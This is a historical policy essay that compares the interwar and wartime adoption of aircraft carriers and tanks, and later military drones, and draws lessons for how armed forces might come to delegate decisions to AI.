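In 1925 Captain Joseph Reeves, the head of the tactics department at the Naval War College in Newport, took command of the Langley, a converted coal ship that was the U.S. Navy's experimental carrier. Its officers doubted that it could safely carry more than 12 planes. Reeves got at least 42 aboard, and in a 1928 exercise the ship launched 35 in seven minutes. The college used results from the fleet to improve its next round of war games.

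### Moffett's bureau and the observer course

Reeves owed the command to Rear Admiral William Moffett, who ran the Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics from its creation in 1921 until his death in 1933. The bureau controlled its own funds, so it could work for years on engines and arresting gear (the equipment that stops a landing plane) without defending each item in the annual budget. Moffett also accepted a high rate of damage to aircraft in peacetime to find out what worked.

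The bureau's other task was to give aviators a career. A law that van Tol dates to 1925 required the commanders of carriers, seaplane tenders and naval air stations to be aviators. Flying could now lead to command of a large ship, and from there towards an admiral's rank.

The rule created an immediate shortage, because officers who had learned to fly when young were still too junior to command a big ship. The Navy filled the gap with a short course that qualified senior officers as aviation observers. They learned to navigate and observe from the air but did not become pilots, and the qualification allowed them to command a carrier. Moffett took the course in 1922 and Reeves in 1925. Ernest King and William Halsey, later leading admirals of the Second World War, trained as pilots in mid-career.

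In a 2016 history of the American carrier force, Edwards distinguishes sharply between career aviators and these latecomers, who often took up aviation to get ahead. But a promotion pathway is meant to attract ambitious people, and without the latecomers the Navy would have had almost nobody to put in charge. Edwards counts only two American admirals who were career aviators on the eve of Pearl Harbor, 20 years after the bureau opened.

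Moffett took care not to alarm the rest of the Navy. Testifying to Congress in 1928, he mostly described carriers as a help to battleships and mentioned raids as a secondary use. Mayer cites a suggestion that this disguised a bolder plan. Either way, it let battleship admirals support aviation without voting against their own ships. Moffett also benefited when Billy Mitchell, an Army general, campaigned to move all military aircraft into one independent service, because this put pressure on the Navy to show that it could use planes well at sea. A presidential commission rejected Mitchell's plan in 1925.

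### Mock attacks on the Panama Canal and Pearl Harbor

In the fleet exercise of early 1929, Reeves took the Saratoga, a much larger carrier than the Langley, away from the battleships. The Saratoga slipped past the defenders and launched 83 planes in a simulated attack on the Panama Canal. The attack was a complete surprise, although the umpires ruled the Saratoga sunk several times after the launch. In 1932 planes from the Lexington made a mock attack on Pearl Harbor, nearly ten years before Japan's attack.

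Jones (2026), in *Strategic Adaptation Under Fire*, finds that the official reports on both exercises focused on operational shortcomings and drew few conclusions about strategy. The reports' writers were not simply hostile to aviation, and senior admirals, including Henry Wiley and William Pratt, praised the canal raid warmly. Praise didn't affect the budget, but acting on the result would have meant buying carriers with money meant for battleships.

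The caution was mostly reasonable given the planes of 1929. The canal and the moored ships were stationary targets, but to replace the battleship, planes had to sink one that was moving at speed and shooting back. Van Tol points out that the bombs of the 1920s could not sink such ships, and that naval aircraft could not have carried bombs that would. Torpedoes could sink them, but a torpedo plane's approach was close to suicidal against a ship with anti-aircraft guns. Carriers were also fragile, with no radar and weak anti-aircraft defences, so the side that was slower to find its enemy might lose everything. The General Board, a panel of senior officers that reviewed ship designs, had warned in the early 1920s against relying on "mere theories as to the future development of new and untried weapons".

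The caution is harder to defend by the later 1930s. Planes were improving quickly, yet King's 1939 guidance still warned against using carriers for sustained strikes. Treaties and budgets had kept the number of carriers too small for large experiments. It was prudent not to stake the fleet on carriers, but the Navy could have kept studying them in war games, which cost little. Van Tol finds no record that Newport studied several carriers working together in the 1930s. This is puzzling, since Reeves commanded the whole fleet for part of that decade.

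### From improvisation in 1942 to Task Force 58

The attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941 crippled the American battleships in the Pacific but missed the carriers, so the Navy had to fight with what it had left. Jones describes the early battles as partly improvised. At Midway in June 1942, American dive-bombers destroyed a Japanese carrier force, but the American squadrons attacked without coordination, and the torpedo planes had no fighter protection and suffered heavy losses. Around Guadalcanal that autumn, the carriers sailed singly or in loose pairs, launched their planes on conflicting schedules, and directed their fighters unreliably. The Navy lost the Wasp and the Hornet in the campaign, and the Enterprise was badly damaged.

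At first, officers shared lessons slowly, mostly by memo. Osborne Hardison, the captain of the Enterprise, wrote that "what is urgently needed is a sound doctrine". Rear Admiral Frederick Sherman drafted principles for handling carriers in tight groups, with coordinated launches and a standard way of directing fighters. King's staff did not issue its bulletins on the autumn battles until March 1943.

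Even committed aviators disagreed about the lessons. Early in 1943 Sherman argued that carriers should sail together for defence, while Admiral Ramsey argued that they should sail separately for flexibility in attack. They tested both approaches by taking turns commanding the two available carriers, and according to Edwards the trials ended in a draw.

New equipment settled the argument over whether to group carriers. Large Essex-class carriers began to arrive in 1943, with better radar, radios that could carry four conversations at once, and transponders that identified friendly planes. Officers in each carrier's combat information centre combined this information to plot the positions of ships and planes and direct the fighters. A group of carriers could now defend itself much better, which removed the main objection to grouping them.

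On 10 June 1943 the Pacific Fleet issued PAC-10, a common doctrine that let commanders move carriers between groups without retraining the crews. In January 1944 Marc Mitscher, a career aviator, took over the fast carriers, now called Task Force 58. Raids began at dawn with fighters clearing the sky of enemy aircraft. Bombers followed in successive deckloads, so attacks that had come in a single pulse were now nearly continuous.

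Jones takes this as evidence that a technology has little strategic effect until institutions learn to use it, but concedes that in 1942 the learning came more from individual commanders than from the Navy as an organisation. Edwards attributes the delay to a shortage of ships, weak defences and battleship officers' control of senior posts. The inconclusive trials of early 1943 support Edwards's explanation, because nobody could learn to handle a large group of carriers with only two. But new ships and doctrine were not enough either. In November 1943, with PAC-10 in force, Admiral Raymond Spruance, who was not an aviator, assigned the carrier groups to fixed defensive sectors during landings in the Central Pacific, so they lost their mobility.

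Edwards thinks aviators would have used the carriers better. The evidence is mixed. Frank Jack Fletcher, another non-aviator, commanded at Midway, the most successful carrier battle of the period. Halsey, who had qualified as a pilot, chased the Japanese carriers at Leyte Gulf in October 1944 and left the landing force exposed. Still, the Navy acted as if Edwards were right. After Spruance held Task Force 58 back to protect another landing in June 1944, King ordered every non-aviator in command of a task force to take an aviator as chief of staff. The Navy had already persuaded a reluctant House committee in January 1942 to raise the limit on aviator admirals from 9 to 31, and by the end of 1944 it had about 47.

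### Japan moved first and could not recover

Japan concentrated its carriers about two years before the United States did. From fighting in China from 1937, its navy learned to mass planes against a single point and to keep carriers together for protection. In April 1941 it formed the First Air Fleet, which put the carriers under one command, and that December six of them launched about 350 planes at Pearl Harbor in two waves. Japan adopted this new way of fighting without an aviator in charge of the fleet. Its commander, Nagumo Chuichi, was a torpedo specialist.

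Japanese carriers relied on surprise and mobility and had no radar to direct their fighters. Cautious American officers had worried about this weakness, and at Midway the Americans sank four of the six carriers that had attacked Pearl Harbor. Jones adds that Japan began the war with better carrier aircraft and more experienced pilots, but its training system was too narrow to replace the pilots it lost.

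Daniels (2023), in *How revisiting naval aviation's lessons can (and cannot) inform military AI innovation*, blames a Japanese naval hierarchy that failed to develop officers with aviation experience and undervalued the carrier. That may help explain why Japan did not recover, but it fits poorly with Japan's early lead. Industrial capacity also explains a good deal. Daniels counts seven new Japanese carriers in 1942 and 1943 against ninety American ones, though the American total must include many small escort carriers.

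### How Britain lost its lead

In 1918 British planes flew from a ship to bomb German airship sheds, something no other navy could have done. But that April Britain had merged its naval and army air services into the Royal Air Force (RAF). The navy lost control of its aircraft and most of the officers who had experimented with them, including those who might have championed naval aviation as William Moffett did in the US Navy. Airmen now had to believe in strategic bombing to be promoted, while naval officers had better routes to promotion than aviation.

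The RAF also bought all the aircraft. Each plane for the navy meant one fewer for bombing, so the RAF opposed letting carriers hold more aircraft. The navy could take its case only to the Air Ministry, which was often hostile, while Moffett could go to Congress or the newspapers. The government decided in 1937 to return the carrier aircraft to the navy and completed the transfer in 1939, the year war broke out.

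By 1941, according to Edwards, American carriers had one plane for every 537 tons of ship and British carriers one for every 1,430. The Washington naval treaty of 1922 had allowed each navy 135,000 tons of carriers, enough for about 250 planes at the American ratio and 94 at the British. Edwards attributes the American advantage to the engines and aircraft that Moffett's bureau had insisted on developing for carriers. But part of the gap was deliberate, because the British accepted the extra weight of armoured decks on their newer carriers to help them survive attack from land bases around the Mediterranean.

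Besides air force control, the Royal Navy was held back by its ships. Britain had built its early carriers before anyone knew what a carrier needed, and it could not afford to replace them. Van Tol doubts that the navy could have overcome their limits even if it had wanted an independent strike force. The navy also had a firm idea, based on the First World War, of what naval aircraft were for, and no institution like Newport in which to question it. Even so, in November 1940, planes from a single British carrier torpedoed three Italian battleships in harbour at Taranto.

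### How few states followed

Horowitz distinguishes the spread of aircraft carriers from the spread of carrier warfare, which requires a lot of money and reorganisation. Most states have preferred to counter carriers with submarines and anti-ship missiles. *Book Review*, a critique of the theory, takes Horowitz to count only the United States as a successful adopter. It objects that this standard is too high, since it seems to demand a supercarrier with a full group of escorts and so excludes France's smaller Charles de Gaulle.

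The number is larger if it includes every state that flies fixed-wing aircraft from ships. In the mid-2010s the Atlantic Council's *A thought experiment in bureaucratic rivalries, foregone technologies, and alternative histories* listed seven: Brazil, China, France, Italy, Russia, Spain and the United States. India, which the list omits, makes eight. Most of these fleets are tiny. *Passing the Baton* (2014) notes that the American carrier fleet was larger than all the others combined, in both ships and tonnage, as it had been in the summer of 1945.

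Seventy years after the war, either one state or eight had adopted carrier warfare, depending on how adoption is defined. Anyone using carriers as a base rate for military AI has to choose a definition first.

### Dates and scores

| Navy | First convincing demonstration | Formal authorisation | Routine reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1929 against a fixed target; 1942 against ships under way | June 1943 (PAC-10) | Early 1944 (Task Force 58) |
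| Japan | From 1937, in China | April 1941 (First Air Fleet) | December 1941, but not sustained after heavy losses |
| Britain | 1918 against a land target; 1940 against anchored battleships | No clear date | Not before late 1944 |

The American lag from demonstration to authorisation is 14 years if the 1929 canal raid counts as a convincing demonstration, and one year if the count starts in 1942. The later date is better for carriers as the main force of a fleet, because the 1929 exercise persuaded admirals only that carriers could raid. But a forecaster in 1929 would also have had to forecast when planes would be able to sink a moving fleet. It took a war to bring about routine reliance on carriers, 15 years after the canal raid.

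| Theory | Evidence for | Evidence against | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian intervention (Posen) | Congress made flying a condition of command | British ministers set naval aviation back by creating the RAF | Weak |
| Promotion pathway (Rosen) | The command rule kept ambitious officers in aviation | Japan massed its carriers under a torpedo specialist | Strong for the United States |
| Rivalry between services | Mitchell's campaign pushed the US Navy to prove its case | Once the RAF had won in Britain, progress slowed | Strong while ownership was in dispute |
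| Organisational culture | Newport tested ideas, while the Royal Navy deferred to rank | Japan's navy was also hierarchical and moved first | Mixed |
| Change from below | Commanders' memos of 1942 fed into PAC-10 | The new methods also needed ships and radar | Strong for the last step |
| Adoption capacity (Horowitz) | High cost and heavy reorganisation kept adopters few | It gives no date | Strong on who, weak on when |
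| General-purpose technology (Ding and Dafoe) | None, because the carrier is a narrow invention | None, for the same reason | Not tested |
| Gradual consensus (Neads and colleagues) | By 1940 most admirals accepted a balanced fleet | It took Pearl Harbor to put carriers first | Strong until 1940 |

Rosen's theory fits the American case best, but the promotion pathway was slower to produce senior officers than the theory suggests. It produced pilots and captains in time for the war but hardly any admirals, so established officers who had converted to aviation filled the senior posts until wartime promotions caught up. For the Army's AI officers, this makes converting established colonels look more important than the first intake of captains.

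The RAF neglected carriers because it cared more about bombing. The Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command would also put one organisation in charge of a new kind of weapon, but it would have no such competing priority, since it would be created for autonomous weapons. The British experience is more relevant to the services' existing branches, if they lose their own experimenters to the new command.

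### What does not carry over to AI

The US Navy could not practise with large groups of carriers before 1943 because it didn't have them, and ships take years to build. By contrast, a force can install software on thousands of machines and run it alongside a human staff to compare their answers. The wait for equipment should therefore be much shorter for AI systems that give advice, though autonomous vehicles still have to be manufactured.

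The bigger difference is in who gains authority. As carriers displaced battleships, authority passed from gunnery officers to aviators, so some officers always had a career interest in the next step. When a machine takes over a decision, the officer who used to make it loses authority and no other officer necessarily gains it. The specialists who maintain the software may become more important, but they don't take over command. Delegation is therefore likely to have less support inside a force than Moffett had, and pressure from politicians or the enemy may matter more.

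Carrier aviation came closest to delegation in the control of defensive fighters. In early American trials the senior pilot in the air directed them. American observers with the British fleet in the Mediterranean saw that an officer on the ship did this better by radar, and Halsey confirmed it in exercises in 1941. By 1943 the new combat information centres were built around the same arrangement. Pilots gave up this decision within a few years because someone else had a better view of the battle, but that person was another officer, who could explain a mistake and answer for it.

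## Tanks and the end of horse cavalry, 1916 to 1942

Navies had to wait for enough carriers before they could learn to fight with groups of them. The British first used tanks in battle on the Somme in September 1916, but most armies took about twenty years to build divisions around them. The US Army still had horse cavalry divisions when it entered the Second World War.

### Ground gained or men saved

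Early tanks moved at walking pace, broke down often and sank in mud. Ernest Swinton, one of the British officers who helped develop them, promoted them as a way to save infantrymen's lives. But most commanders judged an attack by how far it moved the front, and the first tank attacks moved it little.

In Rosen's account, the British Army's main difficulty was working out how much the tank was worth. Britain was fighting a war of attrition, hoping to win by using up Germany's supply of men. If Britain lost *b* of its *B* remaining men in an attack and Germany lost *g* of its *G*, the attack brought victory closer only if *b*/*B* was smaller than *g*/*G*. The army could count its own losses, *b*, but could do little more than guess at Germany's, *g*.

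The historian Halewood finds that officials in London could not produce a convincing estimate of German losses between 1915 and 1917. Field Marshal Douglas Haig, who commanded the British forces in France, used dubious figures from headquarters to argue that attrition was working. Prime Minister David Lloyd George could not refute these figures, and that influenced the decision to allow the Passchendaele offensive of 1917.

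The tank helped by reducing *b*, the one number the army knew. Rosen finds that the tank's value became clear only when planners began to judge operations by the manpower they used. The attack at Cambrai on 20 November 1917 gave them a good comparison. J.F.C. Fuller, a Tank Corps staff officer, wanted a large raid to show what tanks could do, and Forces News notes that the ground at Cambrai was drier and harder than at Passchendaele. Timewise Traveller's *The Western Front* gives the number of fighting tanks as 378. They helped break the German line in three places on the first day, but German counter-attacks later retook much of the ground.

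Cambrai was roughly a draw in territory, but breaking a fortified line there took far fewer men than at Passchendaele. Men were also becoming scarcer. In December the British agreed to take over another 25 miles of front, almost 30 per cent more, without a similar increase in manpower, according to Weapons and Warfare's *The Tanks at Cambrai*.

Rosen adds that even with better measurement, the army had no central way to collect lessons about tanks and turn them into doctrine. Factories also delivered only about a third of the tanks in 1918 that planners had forecast in March. Whitney (1960), in *The Problem of Introducing the Tank into the British Army*, argues that reactionary officers were not the only problem and that the whole country and its government also had to adjust.

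### Who closed the experimental forces

In 1927 the British Army assembled the Experimental Mechanised Force on Salisbury Plain, which put tanks, armoured cars, motorised infantry and artillery under one commander. The War Office broke it up at the end of 1928 and said the infantry and cavalry now needed to try out the vehicles themselves. Money was short, and George Milne, the head of the army, probably also wanted to reassure the older regiments.

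After seeing the British force, the US secretary of war, Dwight Davis, ordered an American one. It assembled at Camp Meade, Maryland, in the summer of 1928, but its tanks were obsolete and it lasted only a few months. The Army formed another in 1930 under Colonel Daniel Van Voorhis. This one was supposed to be permanent, but the Army disbanded it a year later and gave its equipment to the cavalry (Seals 2009, *In Defense of the Horse*). Douglas MacArthur, the new chief of staff, wanted every branch to mechanise itself. He warned that cavalry had to replace or assist the horse or "pass into the limbo of discarded military formations".

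Neither Milne nor MacArthur was a cavalryman. Both spread the vehicles across the army. This sounded progressive, but it meant that for some years nobody had the job of finding out what a large mechanised formation could do.

### Infantry tanks and cavalry tanks

The British kept a separate Royal Tank Corps and made a tank brigade permanent in 1934. In 1937 they formed a Mobile Division, largely from cavalry regiments that were giving up their horses. They bought slow, heavily armoured tanks to accompany infantry and faster ones for the work cavalry used to do. Their problems went beyond conservatism. An article in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, calls the British concept of war highly innovative but says it relied too much on tanks and neglected combined arms, in which tanks, infantry and artillery fight together.

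In 1918 General Philippe Pétain, France's commander-in-chief, predicted that aircraft and tanks would decide the battle of 1919. The plan, which Weapons and Warfare quotes, was for 3,720 tanks on every 30 kilometres of front, or one every eight metres. Nearly all were to be light tanks of the kind that advanced with the infantry, and in 1920 France put its tanks under the infantry. The cavalry later bought tanks too, but called them *automitrailleuses*, or machine-gun cars. The cavalry had a mechanised division by 1935, while the infantry's tanks did not get armoured divisions until January 1940. That May, France had at least as many tanks as Germany but had scattered many of them in small units.

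Americans also got around restrictions on tanks by renaming them. Congress gave tanks to the infantry in 1920, after General John Pershing testified that they should remain a supporting arm. The cavalry officer Adna Chaffee therefore ordered tanks as "combat cars", according to *From Horses to Tanks* (Hayes, 2025).

The Treaty of Versailles banned Germany from having tanks, so Germany tested them secretly in the Soviet Union. In October 1935 it created three panzer divisions, which combined tanks with motorised infantry, artillery and engineers. The cavalry got its own version, the light division. After the light divisions did poorly in Poland in 1939, the army converted them into panzer divisions within months.

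Rapid growth from 1935 also gave Germany an advantage that had little to do with openness to new ideas, because the army could add tank divisions while its older branches grew too. The US Army hardly grew for most of the interwar period, so a new tank unit usually took its men from an existing one.

### The last chief of cavalry

The American cavalry learned very little about itself from the First World War. Only one mounted squadron fought in France, and only briefly. In 1919 a board of officers reaffirmed the prewar doctrine. American troopers usually rode to battle and fought on foot, so they could argue that the failure of European cavalry charges did not apply to them.

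*"Greasy Automatons" and "The Horsey Set"* (Tedesco, 1995), a thesis by a former armoured cavalry officer, is the fullest account of what followed. Tedesco finds that most cavalry officers stood between the reformers and the defenders of the horse, expecting machines to matter but wanting proof. One colonel wrote in 1935 that new equipment had to pass an "acid test" before the cavalry gave up centuries of experience for a "gadget".

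Some of the opposition had little to do with performance. Colonel H.S. Stewart of the Indian Army told American readers that the cavalry spirit came from living with horses, and that men who enjoyed engineering seldom cared about tactics. General Hamilton Hawkins, a regular columnist for the *Cavalry Journal*, argued that waves of horsemen firing pistols would do better than tanks. After the German victory in Poland, he wrote that the campaign proved nothing about any branch. Evidence that changed other officers' minds had little lasting effect on this kind of opposition.

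Major General John K. Herr became chief of cavalry in March 1938. He was responsible for the branch's equipment, personnel and training but did not command its units. His much-quoted warning against assuming that "the untried machine can displace the proven and tried horse" comes from a memorandum he sent to the chief of staff on 17 October 1938. *Winged Luddites* (Spataro, Phillips-Levine and Tenbusch, 2022) describes the memorandum as testimony and at one point calls him Kerr.

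Herr's actual testimony to Congress in February 1939 was milder. He said that horses had "stood the acid test of war" and could cross country that no vehicle could, but also that "the iron horse is here to stay". He proposed a corps with one mechanised division and two or three horse divisions.

The main dispute was over where to find the men for a mechanised cavalry division. In October 1938 the General Staff's head of operations agreed with Herr that the division had the highest priority. But the Army would not enlarge the horse cavalry, and Herr would not give up any of its men or animals to create the division. Colonel Willis Crittenberger, a reformer on Herr's staff, had suggested using mechanisation to win support for the whole branch. Herr instead made mechanisation conditional on getting more horses.

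In February 1940 the General Staff wanted 155 men from a horse regiment for a new mechanised squadron. Herr agreed to lend them but said he would rather put new vehicles in storage than have any more units lose their horses. By March, according to an officer's diary, General George Marshall, the new chief of staff, was ignoring Herr completely.

In May 1940, while German tanks were overrunning France, tank units easily beat the horse-mounted 1st Cavalry Division in manoeuvres in Louisiana. On 25 May Chaffee and the senior infantry tank officers met General Frank Andrews, who ran operations for Marshall, in the basement of a local high school. They deliberately left out Herr and the chief of infantry, and agreed to press for a separate tank arm. On 10 July the War Department announced the Armored Force, with Chaffee in command. Chaffee chose the word "armored" because it belonged to neither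 branch and avoided the wording of the 1920 law.

### When horse units stopped mattering

After that day, horse cavalry could no longer claim a role in the main battle, but it could still do other work. During manoeuvres in September 1941, the 1st Cavalry Division covered 44 miles in 20 hours, crossed a swollen river and surprised an armoured division from behind. In the Philippines that winter, a mounted regiment delayed the Japanese while other troops withdrew. On 16 January 1942, one of its lieutenants, Ed Ramsey, led the last American mounted charge and scattered the enemy infantry.

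Geaux Guard Museums' *The Last Hoofbeats* recounts that by early March the defenders had no fodder left, and their commander ordered the slaughter of the horses. The same month, Marshall abolished the posts of the branch chiefs, including Herr's. March 1942 is therefore a reasonable date for when the Army stopped planning around horse cavalry. The 1st Cavalry Division later fought in the Pacific on foot.

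Commanders in North Africa and Sicily still asked for horses. General Dwight Eisenhower accepted that horse cavalry had many uses there but did not think it was worth the shipping space. Horses had become too hard to supply in an army that otherwise ran on fuel. According to Spataro and colleagues, the tank did not formally replace cavalry as a branch until 1950. A forecaster who relied on that legal date would have dated the end of horse cavalry eight years too late.

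### How much of the delay was Herr's?

The case against the cavalry is well known. *Understanding Military Doctrinal Change During Peacetime* (Gallo, 2018) cites the historian Edward Katzenbach, who blamed a culture that preferred whatever had already proved itself in battle. David Johnson accused Herr of silencing reformers to preserve the horse cavalry. Robert Grow, a cavalryman who commanded an armoured division in the war, remembered "a stonewall of reaction firmly mounted on four legs covered with hair".

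Tedesco finds no evidence that Herr set out to suppress debate, but blames the chiefs of cavalry for putting the unity of the branch before its future. Seals, in an essay on the site of an equestrian research foundation, defends Herr more strongly and presents him as a scapegoat. Seals notes that Germany and the Soviet Union both used cavalry divisions in the Second World War. This shows that horses were still useful, but not that the US Army needed more of them at the expense of tanks.

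Lack of money explains much of the earlier delay. By 1930 the US Army ranked seventeenth in the world in size, behind Portugal and Greece, according to The Long Riders Guild Academic Foundation. An infantry officer calculated in 1935 that equipping one troop of scout cars cost as much as providing horses for three regiments. Local politics could also cause delays. A regiment in South Dakota was supposed to become the cavalry's second mechanised regiment, but the state's politicians kept it there, and the Army had to find another.

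Tanks were also unreliable. Even in September 1941 they slid off roads in Louisiana, got stuck in the mud and ran out of fuel. The Army had no clear idea of what they were for. Infantry and cavalry developed overlapping units, and in 1937 the General Staff's head of operations accepted blame for failing to coordinate them. He still rejected a separate tank arm, partly because the hearings in Congress would have revealed how divided the Army was.

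These obstacles reinforced each other. Most cavalry officers wanted proof from large trials, but the Army could not afford the vehicles for them. A small group of committed opponents could therefore delay the change for longer than one would expect from so few people.

Herr personally delayed the Armored Force by at most 21 months, the time between October 1938, when the General Staff was ready to support a mechanised division, and the force's creation. He was not solely responsible even for those months, because in 1939 the staff's head of logistics also opposed the division and the chief of staff changed his mind about it. That is a serious delay when a war is coming, but it is only about 9 per cent of the twenty years between Congress giving tanks to the infantry and the creation of the Armored Force.

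The cavalry is also famous because it was so stubborn, so it is a poor guide to armies in general. Gallo counts five changes in the US Army's official doctrine between 1945 and 2001, only one of them in wartime. Three of the five fundamentally changed how the Army planned to fight.

### Dates for four armies

The dates in the table are for building divisions around tanks, which the German campaigns of 1939 and 1940 demonstrated. They would be different if the innovation were using tanks in large numbers to break a defended line, which Cambrai demonstrated.

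| Army | First convincing demonstration | Formal authorisation | Routine reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | September 1939, in Poland | October 1935 (panzer divisions) | May 1940 |
| Britain | May 1940, by the Germans in France | 1937 (Mobile Division) | From the winter of 1940–41, in North Africa |
| France | May 1940, by the Germans in France | 1935 for the cavalry; January 1940 for the infantry's tanks | Not before its defeat in June 1940 |
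| United States | May 1940, in Louisiana and in France | July 1940 (Armored Force) | From late 1942, in North Africa |

The United States authorised armoured divisions about seven weeks after they were demonstrated in battle, or more than 22 years after if Cambrai counts as the demonstration. Germany, Britain and France all authorised them before anyone had shown in battle that they worked. A forecaster therefore cannot assume that authorisation always follows demonstration.

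Rosen's theory of promotion best explains who made the change in the United States. Van Voorhis and Chaffee had worked on mechanisation for about a decade and become cavalry generals. Van Voorhis outranked Herr, whose general's rank was temporary. Posen's theory of civilian pressure fits less well. Davis started the experiments of 1928, but soldiers designed the Armored Force in 1940, when the secretary of war had frozen all reorganisation until after the summer manoeuvres.

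Promotion does not explain the timing. The reformers were generals by 1938 and still could not get their division. They won when German victories convinced the officers in the middle. Horowitz's theory helps explain France's failure, since France had the money and the tanks but reorganised too late. The four cases suggest that a force's promotions are a guide to whether it can change, and that when it changes depends on its enemies.

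### New machines in old roles

All these armies gave tanks to branches that already had a job for them. The US cavalry's mechanised brigade at Fort Knox used combat cars for traditional cavalry missions, and in doing so its officers learned how to command, supply and repair a fast armoured force. The brigade became the core of the Army's first armoured division.

The same role limited the equipment. Crittenberger, who strongly supported mechanisation, opposed heavier vehicles because they would be too slow for cavalry work. When Chaffee took over the Armored Force, it had fewer than 1,000 tanks, all light and inferior to German tanks.

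The cavalry's other hybrid was a regiment that paired scout cars and motorcycles with horsemen who travelled with their horses by truck. Some officers liked the arrangement, and one remembered commanding a mechanised troop while still playing polo. Its defenders could reasonably point to its speed on the road. Seals quotes one commander whose regiment drove 4,000 miles to the 1940 manoeuvres and back at an average of 25 miles an hour, and says that trained men could load a truck in five to seven minutes. But the horses had to get off beyond the range of enemy artillery, and from there the horsemen could move only as fast as they could ride. Another commander reported that the two halves of the regiment ended up too far apart to work as a team.

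The brigade could fight without horses, so the Army could enlarge it once opinion changed. The mixed regiment repeatedly had to wait for its slower half. The Army's later pairing of Shadow drones with Apache helicopters was more like the mixed regiment, because the drones could not keep up with the helicopters.

Using military AI at level 2, where software recommends and an officer approves, may or may not prepare a headquarters for level 3. If the headquarters can move to level 3 by changing a setting and a rule, its years at level 2 will have prepared it. If its staff, communications and legal checks all depend on somebody approving each step, they will limit the software's speed, and the headquarters will have to reorganise before it can delegate more. George Patton and many other horsemen could keep their commands by moving to tanks, but delegating decisions to AI does not give officers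 a similar way to keep theirs.

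## Drones, from the Predator to Ukraine

Drones let pilots keep their role, much as tanks had let horsemen keep theirs. The pilot leaves the cockpit but still steers the aircraft from the ground, watches through its camera and decides whether to fire. A force can therefore adopt drones quickly without delegating any decisions to them, and most forces have done so.

### Predators over Iraq and Afghanistan

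The Predator is a slow, propeller-driven drone that can watch one place for most of a day. American crews first fired missiles from it in combat over Afghanistan in late 2001. A small team launches it near the war and then hands control to a crew at a base in the United States, where an officer flies it and an enlisted airman runs the sensors.

The US Air Force measures these operations in combat air patrols. One patrol keeps a drone in the air almost continuously, which takes about four aircraft and, by the Air Force's standard, ten pilots. *Actions Needed to Strengthen Management of Unmanned Aerial System Pilots* (2014), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency, lists 12 patrols in fiscal year 2006. In a 2006 review, the Pentagon planned for 21 by 2010, but by 2007 commanders were requesting more than that. By 2008 the Air Force had 23 patrols over Iraq and Afghanistan, according to Air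 Force Medicine, an official Air Force site.

Defense Secretary Robert Gates still thought this was too slow. On 21 April 2008 he told officers at the Air Force's university that getting more surveillance aircraft to the war had been "like pulling teeth". He set up a task force that would report to him every 30 days. Space War's *Military not meeting combat needs* identifies the Air Force's insistence that only certified pilots could fly the drones as one of the obstacles. FlightGlobal reported that three days after the speech, Gates softened his tone and said his criticism was aimed at the bureaucracy of all three services.

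It is hard to say how much of the growth was due to Gates. He said in the same speech that the capability had already doubled in recent months, according to The Vindicator's *Defense secretary criticizes Air Force*. He had been pressing for the increase in private, but commanders were also asking for drones to help stop insurgents planting roadside bombs. The clearest civilian intervention came in 2010, when Gates ordered the Air Force to fund crews for 65 patrols by fiscal year 2013.

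The Air Force found the crews largely by moving pilots from other aircraft to drones. It lengthened these assignments and then extended them indefinitely. It also called up reservists, and from 2009 it sent some new flight school graduates straight to drones. The number of drone pilots rose from about 400 in 2008 to 1,350 in 2013. Even so, units usually had only seven to eight and a half pilots per patrol, and at times six. The Air Force also pulled instructors from training units to fly missions, which left it less able to train new pilots.

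### Promotion caught up later

Flying drones hurt an officer's career, at least at first. GAO compared the results of 24 promotion boards from 2006 onwards and found drone pilots were promoted at lower rates than pilots of crewed aircraft on 21 of them. On nine boards, drone pilots had the lowest rate of any career field.

The boards were not necessarily prejudiced. Air Force documents say that "lower quality pilots are generally sent to RPA squadrons" (RPA, for remotely piloted aircraft, is the service's term for large drones). Two squadron commanders confirmed that most commanders gave up their weaker officers. Drone pilots were also less likely to have advanced degrees or to have attended staff college in person, both of which were associated with promotion. GAO objected that the Air Force had never tested whether flying drones itself reduced an officer's chances. In any case, commanders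 send their weaker people to jobs they don't value. Live Science's *US Air Force Facing Drone Pilot Shortage, Study Finds* describes a study by Colonel Bradley Hoagland, who noted that people held drone pilots in lower esteem than fighter pilots.

In 2010 the Air Force created a career field for officers who fly only drones. To give them leaders, in 2011 it permanently transferred about 475 pilots of crewed aircraft, mostly majors and lieutenant colonels, much as the interwar Navy had converted senior officers to aviation. The secretary of the Air Force had also been instructing promotion boards since 2008 to consider drone pilots' contributions.

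The promotion gap then mostly closed. GAO's *Air Force Pilot Promotion Rates Have Increased* (2019) found that from 2013 to 2017 drone pilots reached major and lieutenant colonel at about the same rate as other pilots. In 2017, 15 of 20 eligible drone pilots became lieutenant colonels, compared with 75 of 90 fighter pilots. Promotion to colonel still lagged. In 2016, one of five drone pilots was promoted, compared with 32 of 51 fighter pilots, but five is too few to tell much. A more reliable warning sign was the shortage of staff posts for drone pilots, which prepare officers for senior rank. In 2018, 83 staff posts required a drone pilot and 330 required a fighter pilot.

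This sequence fits poorly with Rosen's theory that a promotion pathway has to come first. The Air Force relied on Predators by 2008, two years before drone pilots had their own career field and about five years before their promotion rates caught up. Wartime demand led it to staff the ground control stations without career incentives. A military could likewise come to rely on AI well before its AI specialists reach senior rank. However, the Predator took no decisions away from officers, so they had less reason to resist it than they might have with AI.

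### The carrier drone and the tanker

The Navy's X-47B was an experimental jet with no cockpit. In July 2013 it became the first aircraft to land on an aircraft carrier by itself, and it later refuelled in the air. It came out of a joint programme that the Navy and Air Force began in 2003. Two earlier drones, both X-45As, had coordinated with each other and attacked simulated anti-aircraft missile sites.

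Spataro and colleagues, three serving officers, want such aircraft on carriers. In their plan, a commander would set the aims and somebody would be able to stop the aircraft, but people would not necessarily take part in each attack. This is level 3, so the carrier drone was a proposal to delegate, which the Predator never was.

The Air Force left its joint programme with the Navy in 2006, and the Navy cancelled its own programme in 2015. The Navy replaced it with the MQ-25 Stingray, an unarmed drone that refuels other aircraft.

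Spataro and colleagues argue that naval aviators limited drones in order to protect the piloted fighter. They show that aviators had the power to do this. In 2015, 26 per cent of admirals were aviators, and by 2022 aviators commanded five of the nine carrier strike groups. Graduates of the Navy's elite fighter and test-pilot schools held about 52 per cent of the leadership posts in the authors' own air wing but were only 20 per cent of naval aviators. Two of the three authors fly in Navy fighters, so they are arguing against their own community.

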